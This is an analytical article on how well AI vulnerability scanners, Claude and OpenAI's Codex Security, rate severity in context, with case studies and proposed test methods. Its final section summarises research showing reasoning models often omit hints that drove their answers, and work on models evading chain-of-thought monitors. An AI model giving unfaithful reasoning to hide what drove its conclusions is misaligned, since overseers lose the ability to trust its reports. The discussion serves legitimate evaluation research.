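| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's and the firms' ratings were the same for 88.0% of the findings and within one level for 97.9%. Rating every finding "high" would have matched the firms' ratings 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, so Claude's ratings predicted the firms' ratings fairly well.

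The firms confirmed 96% of Claude's high ratings but only 56% of its critical ones. When they disagreed with Claude, its rating was higher than theirs in 169 cases and lower in 56.

How much this matters depends on how a team uses the ratings. The firms rated 189 flaws critical, and Claude had rated 170 of those critical too. A team that started with the 302 flaws Claude rated critical would have covered 90% of the ones the firms considered critical, but it would also have handled 132 that the firms rated lower. Claude had rated five of the firms' critical flaws medium or low, so the team would have reached those later.

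### Why the figures differ so much

The published figures use different measures. In April and November, Anthropic counted exact matches on a four-level scale. In May, it counted how many flaws stayed in the top two levels. In the November table, firms rated 1,373 of the 1,430 flaws Claude had rated high or critical at one of those levels, which is 96% on the May measure. The equivalent figure in May, leaving out findings that weren't real, was 69%.

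Claude's ratings may have improved between May and November, but much of the difference probably comes from which flaws the November table includes. By May, reviewers had lowered 493 real flaws to medium or low. The November table should also include earlier findings, yet it has only 57 flaws that Claude rated high or critical and a firm rated medium or low. Unless reviewers later changed many of their ratings, more than 400 of the lowered flaws are missing from the table.

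They may be missing because the ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the high and critical ones first. A flaw that a firm lowers to medium could then go unreported for longer and be left out of the comparison. This can't be the whole explanation, because the table includes 402 flaws that firms rated medium. But if reporting depends even partly on the firm's rating, the 88% overstates how often firms agree with Claude across all the findings they review.

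Severity ratings also depend on who gives them. A firm starts from a report that Claude helped to produce, and its reviewer may be influenced by Claude's rating if they see it first. A maintainer is more likely to start from how people use the software. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific severity rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw. It says the firms' ratings tend to be lower than Claude's because the firms take these rules into account.

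Comparisons with maintainers have a selection problem of their own. A maintainer who considers a bug trivial may fix it without publishing an advisory, so the ledger may have no maintainer's rating for it. Garrity's comparison could therefore omit some of the flaws that maintainers took least seriously, and so understate Claude's over-rating. Echo's 27 flaws were among the first that maintainers fixed and published, so they may not be typical either.

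### Temporal: from critical to low

Companies use Temporal to run multi-step jobs called workflows. One installation can serve several teams or customers, each with a separate area called a namespace. A bug let a user in one namespace delete, reset or send signals to workflows in another. Claude rated the bug critical. Temporal's maintainers gave it a CVSS version 4.0 score of 2.3, which is low.

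The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists several preconditions in NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*. The code could have revealed some of them:

| Condition for an attack | Could the code reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker has a user account with write access to a namespace | Yes, the code defines the roles |
| The attacker knows or can guess the identifiers of the victim's workflows | It shows that the attacker needs them, but not how guessable they are |
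| The installation lets internal components act across namespaces | It shows what such a component can do, but not who runs one |

For the third condition, the technical explanation in Anthropic's report to the maintainers, *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), names an internal component that gives administrator rights to every request it receives. The attack depends on this behavior. Claude seems to have rated the flaw as if every installation used that component, although NVD describes it as one possible configuration.

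This looks more like a failure to weigh a known fact than a lack of information. The rating also calls for caution because the finding came only from reading the code, and nobody had reproduced the attack when Anthropic sent the report. An attempt to reproduce it on an installation that had neither the component nor an equivalent set-up would have failed, and Claude could then have included the condition in its rating.

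Temporal's low score is also debatable. Help Net Security reports that the attacker's namespace already holds a privileged internal credential, which could suggest that the attacker must first steal one. But according to NVD, the credential belongs to the server's worker process, and the bug let an ordinary user misuse it. The low score depends on the other conditions and on the maintainers' judgement that an attack would do limited damage.

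That damage would vary between installations. If the only users are a company's own employees, the attacker would have to be a malicious employee or someone who has taken over an employee's account. The flaw also affected Temporal Cloud, the hosted service, when the attacker's and victim's namespaces were on the same part of it. There the attacker could be another customer, but the published score is 2.3 in both cases.

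### MinIO: from critical to medium

MinIO stores files, often across several machines. It had a flaw that let an attacker read files outside the folders set aside for storage. Claude rated the flaw critical, the outside firm rated it high and the maintainer rated it medium, according to a copy of the finding's record on Vulners, a vulnerability search site.

The most important precondition for an attack is a token signed with the cluster's root password, which every machine in the cluster holds (GitLab, *CVE-2026-42600*, 2026). Anyone with that password can presumably already access the stored data, so the flaw mainly gives them access to other files on the machine. The official score in NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* is 6.9 out of 10, which reflects that the attacker needs high privileges and cannot alter data.

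This precondition could have been easier to find in the code than Temporal's, because the program has to check the token before it handles the request. The code also determines which installations are vulnerable, since MinIO doesn't offer the affected function when it runs on a single machine. Readers can't check whether Claude noticed either fact, because Anthropic withdrew its report on 19 August and now withholds the text. The remaining public record, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), gives no reason.

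"Medium" isn't right for every MinIO cluster either. If the program runs under a restricted account, the attacker can read only that account's files, though these may include encryption keys. GitLab warns that if MinIO runs in a container with administrator rights, the attacker could read any file on the host machine, including credentials for the company's wider container platform. The official version ran this way by default for a long time.

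Those credentials could give access to other systems, much as the deployment key on the shop's build server gives access to the payment server. But the official score includes no damage to subsequent systems. A company with the riskier set-up would have to add it in the CVSS environmental fields, which few organisations fill in.

### curl: whether a finding is a vulnerability at all

Maintainers sometimes dispute whether a finding is a vulnerability at all. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Claude Mythos Preview. Garrity recounts that they confirmed one as a vulnerability and one as an ordinary bug, and rejected three as false positives. The confirmed vulnerability had low severity.

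Code can behave as a report describes without creating a vulnerability, if the project expects the programs that use the code to guard against the danger. Garrity lists questions that maintainers can answer, including whether the project expects this and whether an attacker can reach the component. A severity rating is meaningless until someone answers these questions.

The one-in-five rate for curl can't be compared with the 94.2% of findings that outside firms confirmed as real, because the firms also count bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix. Five findings are also too few to estimate an error rate, and curl is a particularly hard case. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, so most of the easily found vulnerabilities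 were probably gone.

### Ratings that change between identical runs

All these comparisons use one rating from Claude for each flaw, but the model might give a different rating if asked again. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a month of tests by 11 of the security company's experts. When they ran the same prompt on the same target, the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs.

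Tenable doesn't explain how it calculated this percentage. It could mean that 30% of the ratings changed, or that the number of critical findings rose by 30% because the model found different bugs. The company also sells products for deciding which security problems matter, so it has an interest in showing that AI findings need further checking. Still, any random variation makes contextual judgment harder to test.

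Suppose a model rates the flaw on the shop's build server critical in 70% of runs and high in the other 30%, whether or not the deployment key is there. If a tester runs it once with the key and once without, the rating will drop by chance in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of such tests, and the drop will look like a response to the missing key. The tester has to repeat both versions several times and compare how often each rating appears. People are inconsistent too, like the CVSS users who rated the same flaws differently nine months apart, but repeating a test is much easier with a model.

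Tenable's experts also checked whether attackers could reach and exploit the flaws the model found, and whether existing controls already blocked the attack. Only a fraction of the findings turned out to be true exposures. This check comes closer to assessing environment-specific risk than anything on Anthropic's ledger, but Tenable doesn't say how large the fraction was or how Claude had rated those findings.

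### Reasons to doubt the maintainers

A maintainer's rating can be too low. NVD's analysts sometimes rescore flaws that a software maker has already scored. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HashiCorp Inc* (2025) compares the analysts' ratings with those of HashiCorp, which makes software for managing servers. The two agreed on 246 of 320 metrics. For one flaw, HashiCorp said an attacker needed high privileges, while the analyst found that the attacker needed none.

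That single answer can move such a flaw from medium to high severity. If the flaw is easy to exploit over a network and does high damage to availability alone, its version 3.1 score is 4.9 with high privileges required and 7.5 with none. The analyst isn't necessarily right, but cases like this are why a difference between Claude and a maintainer doesn't automatically count as Claude's error.

Maintainers can also have reasons to prefer a lower rating. A critical advisory alarms users and may oblige the maintainers to drop other work. From January 2027, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will aim to publish details of high and critical flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45 days, unless a fix comes first. It will generally accept the maintainer's rating if the two disagree, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw from high to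 medium could gain 15 days. This incentive can't explain the ratings published so far, because the earlier policy set a 90-day deadline, but it could affect later comparisons.

### What Claude's rating was supposed to measure

Anthropic may not have asked Claude for the same kind of rating the maintainers gave. Garrity thinks the model was probably rating severity generically, and that a prompt written by an expert in severity ratings could produce much more accurate results. The prompts that Carlini and colleagues describe fit this view, since they cover finding and confirming bugs but include no rules for rating them.

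The ledger doesn't include the CVSS metrics behind any of the ratings. With only "critical" and "low" to compare, a reader can't tell whether Claude overestimated the damage to Temporal or ignored how hard the attack was. Garrity (2026) pointed out in an earlier analysis, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that Claude, the firms and the maintainers may have used different standards.

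Anthropic's glossary defines severity as the assessor's rating of "impact". If Claude took that literally, it had reason to ignore preconditions, because they affect how difficult an attack is, not how much damage it does. Deleting another customer's workflows sounds serious if only damage counts. Temporal's score also includes the difficulty of the attack, so the two ratings could differ even if Claude and the maintainers agreed on every fact.

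A model can also improve on its predecessors and still put too many flaws in the top severity category. Epoch AI concluded in June that Claude Mythos Preview assessed severity better than earlier models and produced fewer false positives, which could save reviewers a lot of time.

One way to find out what went wrong would be to give Claude the severity rules it lacked for each project and ask again. If it still rated the Temporal flaw critical, it more likely weighed the facts poorly. If its ratings moved close to the maintainers', the original errors would have come mainly from missing information or an unclear question. The published comparisons don't include this test.

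### Knowing the product without knowing the customer

Maintainers know a program's trust boundaries, the points where it has to check data or requests instead of trusting them. They also know which roles can call a function, which components trust each other and which set-ups are common. Their ratings therefore fall somewhere between a generic worst case and the risk on a particular machine. A model that learned to match these ratings would make better use of preconditions than Claude did with Temporal.

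But maintainers don't know what each user stores, which other systems a machine can reach or what an outage would cost. They also publish a single rating for everyone, so the ledger can't show whether a model changes its rating when the environment changes.

Suppose the online shop keeps its product photos in MinIO. The maintainer's rating is medium however the shop runs MinIO, but the risk to the shop depends on the setup. If the build server is one of several machines in a MinIO cluster, and MinIO runs there in a container with administrator rights, someone with the root password could read the deployment key and use it to take over the payment server. If MinIO runs there under a restricted account that doesn't own the key, the flaw won't expose it. If the photos are on a single-machine installation, the flaw doesn't affect the shop.

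## OpenAI's Codex Security and its editable threat model

OpenAI's agent Codex Security searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and ranks them using a written threat model of the system. A company that writes its own software knows what the software should trust and where it runs, and it can edit the threat model to include this knowledge.

OpenAI announced Codex Security in October 2025 as a private test called Aardvark (OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*), and renamed it when it opened to more customers in March 2026. It is still a research preview, according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security*. It mostly looks for new flaws in a company's own code, which have no published base score to copy. It could still rate them generically by giving every flaw of the same type the same severity.

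### From a repository to a ranked list

Codex Security reads a project's code repository and drafts a threat model, which users can edit. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful threat model covers entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data and privileged actions, and the areas the team wants reviewed first. OpenAI's example is a short paragraph about a program for changing customer accounts. The program accepts files from the public, relies on another service to check identities and can change billing records. The example doesn't mention how much a break-in would cost.

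The agent then looks for flaws, checks them, works out how an attacker could reach them and writes a report. The programmers' plugin sets a flaw's severity only after checking it, during a step that OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan* calls attack-path analysis. The cloud version ranks findings by their expected impact in the user's system, according to OpenAI's March announcement.

Where possible, the agent tests a suspected flaw by trying to reproduce it in an isolated environment. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a website that checks whether a link leads to an approved address, then decodes the link and sends the visitor there. An ordinary code scanner can detect that the check exists, but the agent has to find out whether it still works after the link is decoded. To do this, the agent can extract the relevant lines and run them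 on many generated inputs, or attack a working copy of the whole program.

Czarniak expects such tests to work best when success is obvious, as when a program crashes. A flaw that lets one customer see another's orders causes no crash, so the agent has to know who is allowed to see what. If its attack fails, it can't easily tell whether the flaw doesn't exist or the attack was badly built.

A successful test shows that a flaw is real, but not how much it matters to the company. For example, an attack on a copy of the shop's build server would look the same whether or not the real server held the deployment key, unless the copy included the key and a payment server that accepted it.

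### How the agent sets severity

OpenAI has published its instructions for attack-path analysis, and Kortix's *Security Attack Path Analysis* reproduces them. These instructions are for the plugin, so the cloud version may work differently. The agent first collects facts, including who can connect to the program, what privileges it has and which secrets it handles. It must also look for the strongest evidence against each finding. It then rates impact and likelihood and applies a fixed set of severity rules.

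Some of these facts concern deployment, such as firewall rules and server settings. Many companies keep these in files alongside their code, and the agent has to look for those files. CoSA, which rates flaws by exploring connected functions, doesn't yet do so.

Most of the rules guard against ratings that are too high. A high or critical rating requires a realistic attacker, a credible path and major damage. A flaw usually shouldn't keep such a rating if the attacker already needs administrator access, or if it is dangerous only in combination with something the agent hasn't shown. A few rules guard against ratings that are too low. The agent can't dismiss a finding just because the repository has no evidence that the software faces the internet, and direct access to signing keys or cloud credentials can raise a rating from high to critical.

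Suppose the shop's programmers wrote the program that starts builds on the build server, and it runs commands from anyone on the internal network without requiring a password. Under OpenAI's rules, internal access can't justify a severe rating unless the threat model includes attackers who are already inside the network, so without them the agent would probably rate the flaw medium or low. If a user adds to the threat model that an attacker may control an employee's laptop and that the build server holds a key to the payment server, the rules would allow a critical rating. Those additions could decide whether the shop fixes the flaw this week or leaves it for routine maintenance.

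The agent might discover the key without help if the build program's code loads it and sends finished software to the payment server. But if a programmer copied the key onto the machine by hand, the repository may contain no trace of it. The first version of the instructions let the agent use the network to confirm how the software was deployed. In what appears to be a later version, skills.sh's *Security Attack Path Analysis* (2026), the agent needs the user's explicit permission to use the network for this. Otherwise it has only the repository and whatever the user tells it.

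### Who supplies the business intent

Czarniak argues that source code rarely shows everything a business intends, and that AI agents struggle when people's unwritten assumptions conflict. For example, the shop's code might let every employee see every customer's orders, which could be a serious flaw or exactly what the shop wants for its support staff. On this view, people still have to do the threat modelling, because somebody has to know whether the access is intended.

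OpenAI lets users supply the intent. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* advises them to update the threat model after the first findings appear, so that it matches their architecture, trust boundaries and business context. They can also add a SECURITY.md file to the repository. According to skills.sh's *Define a Security Policy* (2026), this file can state which security properties must hold, what counts as a finding and what is out of scope. Users who scan many repositories at once can attach architecture documents and security policies, according to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, though these documents may be out of date.

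OpenAI's answer also depends on a person who knows the system, so the two positions differ mainly on whether that person can start from the agent's draft. Correcting a draft takes less time than writing a threat model from scratch, so more companies will probably do it. But people may check what the draft contains and overlook what it leaves out. A draft for the shop, for example, would leave out a key that someone copied by hand.

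OpenAI suggests editing the threat model when the findings miss areas the team cares about or appear where the team doesn't expect them. This would help the shop only if someone were already worried about the build server. Neither OpenAI nor Mandiant, Czarniak's employer, appears to have published a comparison of corrected drafts with threat models that people write themselves.

### What the agent learns from a corrected rating

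Users can also correct the agent by changing a finding's criticality. According to OpenAI, the agent can use the change to refine the threat model and improve later scans. The agent keeps what it learns as a written description of the system, which the language model reads the next time it scans the code. OpenAI doesn't describe any change to the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text.

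A changed rating doesn't show why it was changed. Suppose the agent rates a flaw in the shop's photo-import tool high, and a programmer lowers the rating because only two trusted employees can use the tool. The agent could infer that reason and add it to the threat model. It could also conclude that photos are unimportant, or that flaws in file handling are minor. If it concluded that file-handling flaws are minor, it would also lower its rating of a similar flaw on a page where customers upload files. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agent chooses between these conclusions. Users can at least read the threat model and correct a wrong conclusion, which they couldn't do if it were stored in the AI model's weights.

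Written memory works well for local facts, such as where the deployment key is. If the programmers move the key, someone can edit one sentence and the next scan will use the new location. Such facts are of little use for other programs, and could distort their ratings. According to skills.sh's *Security Threat Model*, the plugin prevents this by reusing a saved threat model only for the same repository and the same version of the code. The plugin also leaves a threat model unchanged if the user supplied it, so an outdated sentence about the key would stay until someone removed it.

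Training a model's weights on corrections from many companies might teach it to check which systems a server's keys give access to before rating a flaw on that server. It could use this skill at a new company, but would still need to find out which keys that company's servers hold. If most customers lowered the ratings of flaws in internal systems, the model might also learn the bad habit of lowering them everywhere. Users couldn't find that habit by reading the weights and would have to test for it.

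If Codex Security's ratings for one repository improve over several months, the most likely reason is therefore that the agent has a better description of that repository. The improvement wouldn't show that the agent had become better at judging unfamiliar systems.

### OpenAI's figures

In March, OpenAI reported that the rate of findings with overstated severity had fallen by more than 90% during the private test. It also said that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories, and "noise" by 84% in one case. Maintainers often lowered Claude's severity ratings, so a 90% reduction in the same kind of error would be valuable.

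OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If 60% of findings were over-rated at first, a 90% reduction would leave 6%, but if the starting rate was 10%, it would leave 1%. Similarly, if the false positive rate fell from 80% to just under 40%, users would still see many false positives. The 84% figure for noise comes from a single case, and OpenAI doesn't define "noise".

The announcement also leaves out who judged the ratings, how many findings they checked and how they chose those findings. If the judges were customers correcting their own findings, part of the improvement could come from the agent learning their preferences. That would be useful to those customers but weak evidence of how the agent would do for a new one.

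OpenAI lists 14 CVEs from the agent's scans of open-source projects, though other people also reported two of those vulnerabilities. These findings show that the agent can discover real vulnerabilities, but they don't show whether it rates them correctly.

OpenAI's later figures mostly measure activity. By June, the cloud version had scanned more than 30 million commits (saved changes to code) in more than 30,000 codebases. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had classed more than 500,000 as fixed. A fix suggests that a flaw was worth repairing, but it doesn't confirm the severity rating, because programmers fix minor flaws too. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so outsiders can't work out what share users fixed.

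As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no independent test or user study of Codex Security's severity ratings. VentureBeat reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had submitted its detection claims to an independent audit, and advised security leaders to treat the figures as "indicative, not audited". *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published the code of a command-line version in July but kept access to the scanner restricted. Outsiders can therefore read the severity rules but need OpenAI's permission to see the ratings those rules produce.

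*OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* (Daws, 2026) describes a September expansion to always-on review of new code, which may make mistakes in a threat model matter more. If a threat model wrongly leaves out attackers on the internal network, the omission could affect the rating of every new flaw on an internal system until somebody corrects it.

### Risks rated too low

OpenAI's figures don't include the number of risks that Codex Security rated too low. Without that number, a fall in over-reporting is hard to interpret, because a scanner can over-report less simply by lowering its ratings. Suppose a company has 100 flaws, 30 that deserve a high rating and 70 that deserve a medium one. The table compares three hypothetical scanners.

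| Scanner | Rated too high | Rated correctly | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates everything high | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Rates everything medium | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Considers each flaw's environment | 6 | 90 | 4 |

Replacing the first scanner with the second would reduce over-reporting by 100% and more than double the number of correct ratings, even though the second scanner uses no information about the company's systems and underrates every dangerous flaw. Replacing the first with the third would reduce over-reporting by 91%. OpenAI's figure of "more than 90%" is consistent with either change.

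Codex Security does rate some flaws as severe. OpenAI says the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in the 30 days before the March announcement and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Critical issues appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the commits, which OpenAI presents as evidence that the agent can find serious flaws while keeping noise down. But we can't tell from these totals how many flaws with lower ratings should have been rated high or critical.

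Users are also more likely to notice ratings that are too high than too low. The cloud version recommends a list of the ten most critical issues in each repository. A programmer who finds a trivial flaw on that list will probably lower its rating, but may never look at the build server's flaw in 80th place. Most corrections would then be downgrades, and if the agent used them to refine the threat model, later ratings could be even lower.

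Anyone who wants to check the lower ratings can see the full list of findings. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the agent also logs flaws that didn't pass the sandbox test, and developers can search these logs for real vulnerabilities. To estimate how often the agent underrates risks, people who know the systems could re-rate a random sample of the low-rated and dismissed findings without seeing the agent's ratings. This check would still miss any flaw the agent never found.

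## What these cases can and cannot show about judgment

None of the five AI cases tests contextual judgment directly, though each covers part of it. The table compares their set-ups. The re-rating case has two rows because the cloud study and IBM's product test worked differently.

| Case | What the system knew about the environment | Who set the correct rating | Same flaw in different environments? | Memorised scores ruled out? | Under-rating counted? |
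|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Haddad and colleagues, SSVC questions | One sentence about the employer | CISA for the public questions, the researchers for mission | Yes, three organisations | Partly, in a follow-up study | Yes |
| Goldberg and Engelberg, cloud findings | Live data from the account | Nobody | Same rule on different resources | The agent received the general rating | No |
| Levi and colleagues, product scores | The product or service | Security experts | Apparently, across products | Mostly, by using CVEs from 2025 | Not separately from over-rating |
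| Meulien, bank assistant | Asset and compliance records for six servers | Meulien | Hardly, one CVE on three servers but only one rating to justify | The records contained the scores | No |
| Anthropic, new flaws | The code, but no particular installation | Outside firms and maintainers | No | Largely, because the flaws were new | Yes, for flaws the firms reviewed |
| OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* | The code and an editable threat model | Not stated | Not reported | Largely, because it looks for new flaws | No |

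Only Al Haddad and colleagues deliberately kept the flaws the same while changing the environment. But they changed just one sentence, and their answer key did not account for the flawed software's purpose. In the cloud study and the product test, the settings differed in many ways, any of which could explain a change in rating.

Claude could hardly have remembered published scores for flaws that nobody had published, though there may be a few exceptions, since Garrity found 18 that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. But ruling out memorised scores doesn't show that Claude judged the risk in a particular environment, because a model can also work out a flaw's generic severity from the code and give every machine that same rating. To test for this, a tester could even show the system the generic score, as the cloud study did, and check whether it departs from that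 score when it should.

### How shortcuts produce good scores

A system can do well on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions.

One of their examples is a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal marker visible in the image. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the program could guess fairly well from the hospital alone. Testing it on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut worked there too.

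One likely shortcut in judging environment-specific risk is to treat all internal machines as low priority. Suppose a test has 100 machines with the online shop's flaw. Forty are public payment servers, 40 are isolated laboratory machines, and 20 are internal build servers, half of which hold a deployment key. A program that rates public machines high and all others low will rate 90 machines correctly. It will get the ten build servers with keys wrong, and those are the only machines in the test whose correct rating depends on an attack path.

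The accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of machines. With 80 build servers instead of 20, and 10 of each of the other two kinds, the same program would score 60%. Neither figure shows whether the program traces what a key can open.

### Changing one relevant fact

A contrast set shows whether a system responds to the fact that determines the correct answer. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small changes by hand to test examples from ten existing language datasets, usually changing the correct answer. For example, they might change a few words to make a favourable film review unfavourable. The models did up to 25% worse on the altered examples.

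Gardner and colleagues also counted how often a model got every version of an example right, which is a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. Suppose the 20 build servers form ten pairs, and the two servers in each pair differ only in whether they have the key. The program with the shortcut gets one server right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50%, but it never gets both right. A program that picks "high" or "low" at random also averages 50% accuracy, but it gets both servers right in about a quarter of the pairs.

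Two questions in the bank test resemble such a pair, but they differ in the flaw, the server and the wording. One hints that a production server's importance justifies a higher rating, and the other is the question about the machine that is "only a staging server". A system could therefore get both right by following the hints.

The cloud study comes closer, though its researchers changed nothing themselves. They looked for rules whose severity the agent had raised on some resources and lowered on others. Among the verdicts under those rules, they then looked for ones where the deciding fact lay outside the flagged resource. These made up 29.6% of the 7,243 verdicts with a recorded investigation. Because the rule was the same each time, Goldberg and Engelberg conclude that the outside fact determined whether the agent raised or lowered the severity. That is plausible, but two real servers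 differ in more than one fact, and the researchers identified the deciding fact from the agent's own record of its investigation. A controlled test would change only that fact and run the agent again.

As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, contrast sets can show that a system fails but can't prove that it will succeed elsewhere, because nobody can write out every variation. An agent might respond correctly to a missing deployment key and still overlook a shared password that gives access to the same server.

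Changing only one fact about a network is also hard. If the build server no longer holds the key, some other machine has to deploy the shop's software. If the description doesn't mention that machine, a careful analyst could reasonably suspect that the key is still on the build server. But if the tester adds a second machine to hold the key in that version, the two versions differ in two facts. The tester can mostly solve this problem by including both machines in both versions and changing only which one holds the key.

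### Changes that should make no difference

Some changes should not affect a rating, such as rewording a server's description or listing the machines in a different order. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues used what they call invariance tests to check for this in software that judges whether a piece of text is positive or negative. For one company's commercial service, replacing one place name with another changed the result in about a fifth of the tests.

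Their method also includes directional tests, which specify the direction an answer should move but not how far. For example, adding an insult to a message should not make the software rate it as more positive. Directional tests suit risk ratings because experts often disagree about the exact level. Two analysts may disagree about whether the build server's risk is high or critical but still agree that removing its key should lower the rating.

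A system can pass every invariance test by never changing its answer. A scanner that rates the shop's flaw 9.8 in every environment would pass, for example. Passing is therefore little evidence of judgment unless the same system also responds to changes that affect the risk.

Testers can also be wrong about what is irrelevant. Renaming a server is a fair test only if the AI system has a better source than the name for what the server does. The bank's records include a machine called dev-ci-eu-01, and an analyst with no other information could sensibly take "ci" as a sign that it builds software. Lowering the rating after someone removes those letters would then be reasonable, because a clue is gone.

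### Unfamiliar environments

A shortcut is more likely to fail in a new setting. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of datasets for testing this. In one, a program learns to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images from several hospitals. A standard program was right about 93% of the time on new images from those hospitals and about 70% on images from another hospital.

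The recent CVEs in Levi and colleagues' test and the SSVC follow-up's comparison of older and newer flaws address only whether models rely on remembered facts about vulnerabilities. A model could still apply a familiar rule about internal servers to a flaw published yesterday, because a new flaw can appear in a familiar kind of environment.

Recent flaws may also be unrepresentative. According to Al Haddad and colleagues, the flaws in Vulnrichment had a median age of three months, while the median for the whole CVE catalogue was closer to three years. A model that does well on recent flaws may do worse for a company with a lot of old software.

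For an agent that keeps notes, such as Codex Security, a project counts as unfamiliar only if customers haven't yet corrected the agent's ratings there. Even then, users may have helped write the threat model. OpenAI reports that some paste it into Codex, improve it in conversation, and paste the result back. If the ratings then improve, it may be because the user mentioned the deployment key, because the model asked about it, or both.

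An agent may do worse in a new environment because it relied on a shortcut, or because the new network is larger or has worse records. Testers can check by asking analysts to rate the risks in both environments. If the analysts also do much worse in the new one, it is probably harder, but if only the agent does worse, a shortcut is more likely.

### Removing the evidence

An agent that understands which facts a rating depends on should notice when one is missing. It could then look for the fact, ask for it, or say that it can't give a reliable rating.

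*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives models problems that each lack one necessary fact and tests whether they can choose the question that would supply it. The leading models of the time did well on simple mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Finding out what an attacker could reach from the build server is more like planning than simple mathematics, though newer models may do considerably better.

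In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether 20 models would decline to answer when a question had no known answer or left out essential information. Extra training in reasoning made the models worse at this by 24% on average. Improving a model's problem solving therefore doesn't necessarily help it recognise problems it can't solve.

Researchers can also run this test in reverse, by supplying evidence. Goldberg and Engelberg cite an experiment on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. For problems that depended on how the running parts connected, a model produced correct repairs 11.1% of the time without a map of those connections and 78.0% of the time with it. This is strong evidence that the model used the map. But the experiment measured repairs, and a model can repair a problem correctly without being able to judge how urgent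 it is.

A system can pass a test of missing evidence by always answering "unknown", just as it can pass an invariance test by never changing its answer. A missing-evidence test therefore also needs cases with enough information to answer, where "unknown" counts as an error. Al Haddad and colleagues had the opposite problem, since their answer key gave no credit for "unknown" on the mission question.

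The cloud agent leaves a finding's high rating unchanged when it runs out of budget or finds nothing useful, which makes its judgment harder to evaluate. A quarter of the findings kept their high rating, some perhaps because they deserved it and others because the agent lacked evidence. The agent also reports how strong its evidence is, and that confidence should stay low after a shallow investigation. Goldberg and Engelberg don't report how often an unchanged rating came with low confidence, so readers can't tell the two groups apart.

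### Comparing ratings with later attacks

All the tests so far depend on somebody's opinion of the correct rating. A test could avoid this by comparing ratings with which systems attackers later compromise. The developers of EPSS already make this kind of comparison for exploitation anywhere in the world, and Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried it for individual organisations in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They used 258 features that outsiders can measure, such as badly configured servers, to predict which organisations would report a security incident. Their program identified 90% of those that did and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

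That study predicted incidents for whole organisations. Testing the ranking of individual machines is much harder because one company has few serious break-ins. Suppose a break-in starts with a flaw that the shop's agent had placed in the top tenth of its list. A random ranking would also place that flaw in the top tenth one time in ten, so a single success is weak evidence. Three successes out of three would happen by luck only one time in a thousand, but the shop may not have three serious break-ins in a decade, and by then it will have replaced the agent.

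Repairs also distort the record. If the agent correctly ranks the payment server first, the shop fixes it and nobody breaks in that way. Any later break-in has to come through something the agent ranked lower. A simple count of incidents will therefore make the agent look worse the more accurate its top rankings are and the faster the shop acts on them.

The absence of an attack is also weak evidence that a low rating was correct, since attackers may have overlooked the machine or the shop may have missed an attack. Data on losses across many companies is still a useful check, especially on findings the companies chose not to repair, but none of the five cases includes such data.

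### Whether written reasons show what drove the rating

An easier approach would be to read the agent's reasoning. Modern models often write out their steps before answering, so a tester could look for the step where the deployment key changes the conclusion. This works only if the written steps are faithful, meaning they reflect what produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. They looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, which showed that the hint had affected it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models gave other reasons.

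A published severity score could act as such a hint, leading the agent to give a "critical" rating and then cite only exposure and customer data as its reasons.

A model can easily use a hint like the professor's without writing out its reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that the written steps are more revealing when a task is too difficult for the model to do without them. On that view, reasoning that traces a path from a laptop through the build server to the payment server deserves more trust than a remark that customer data is important.

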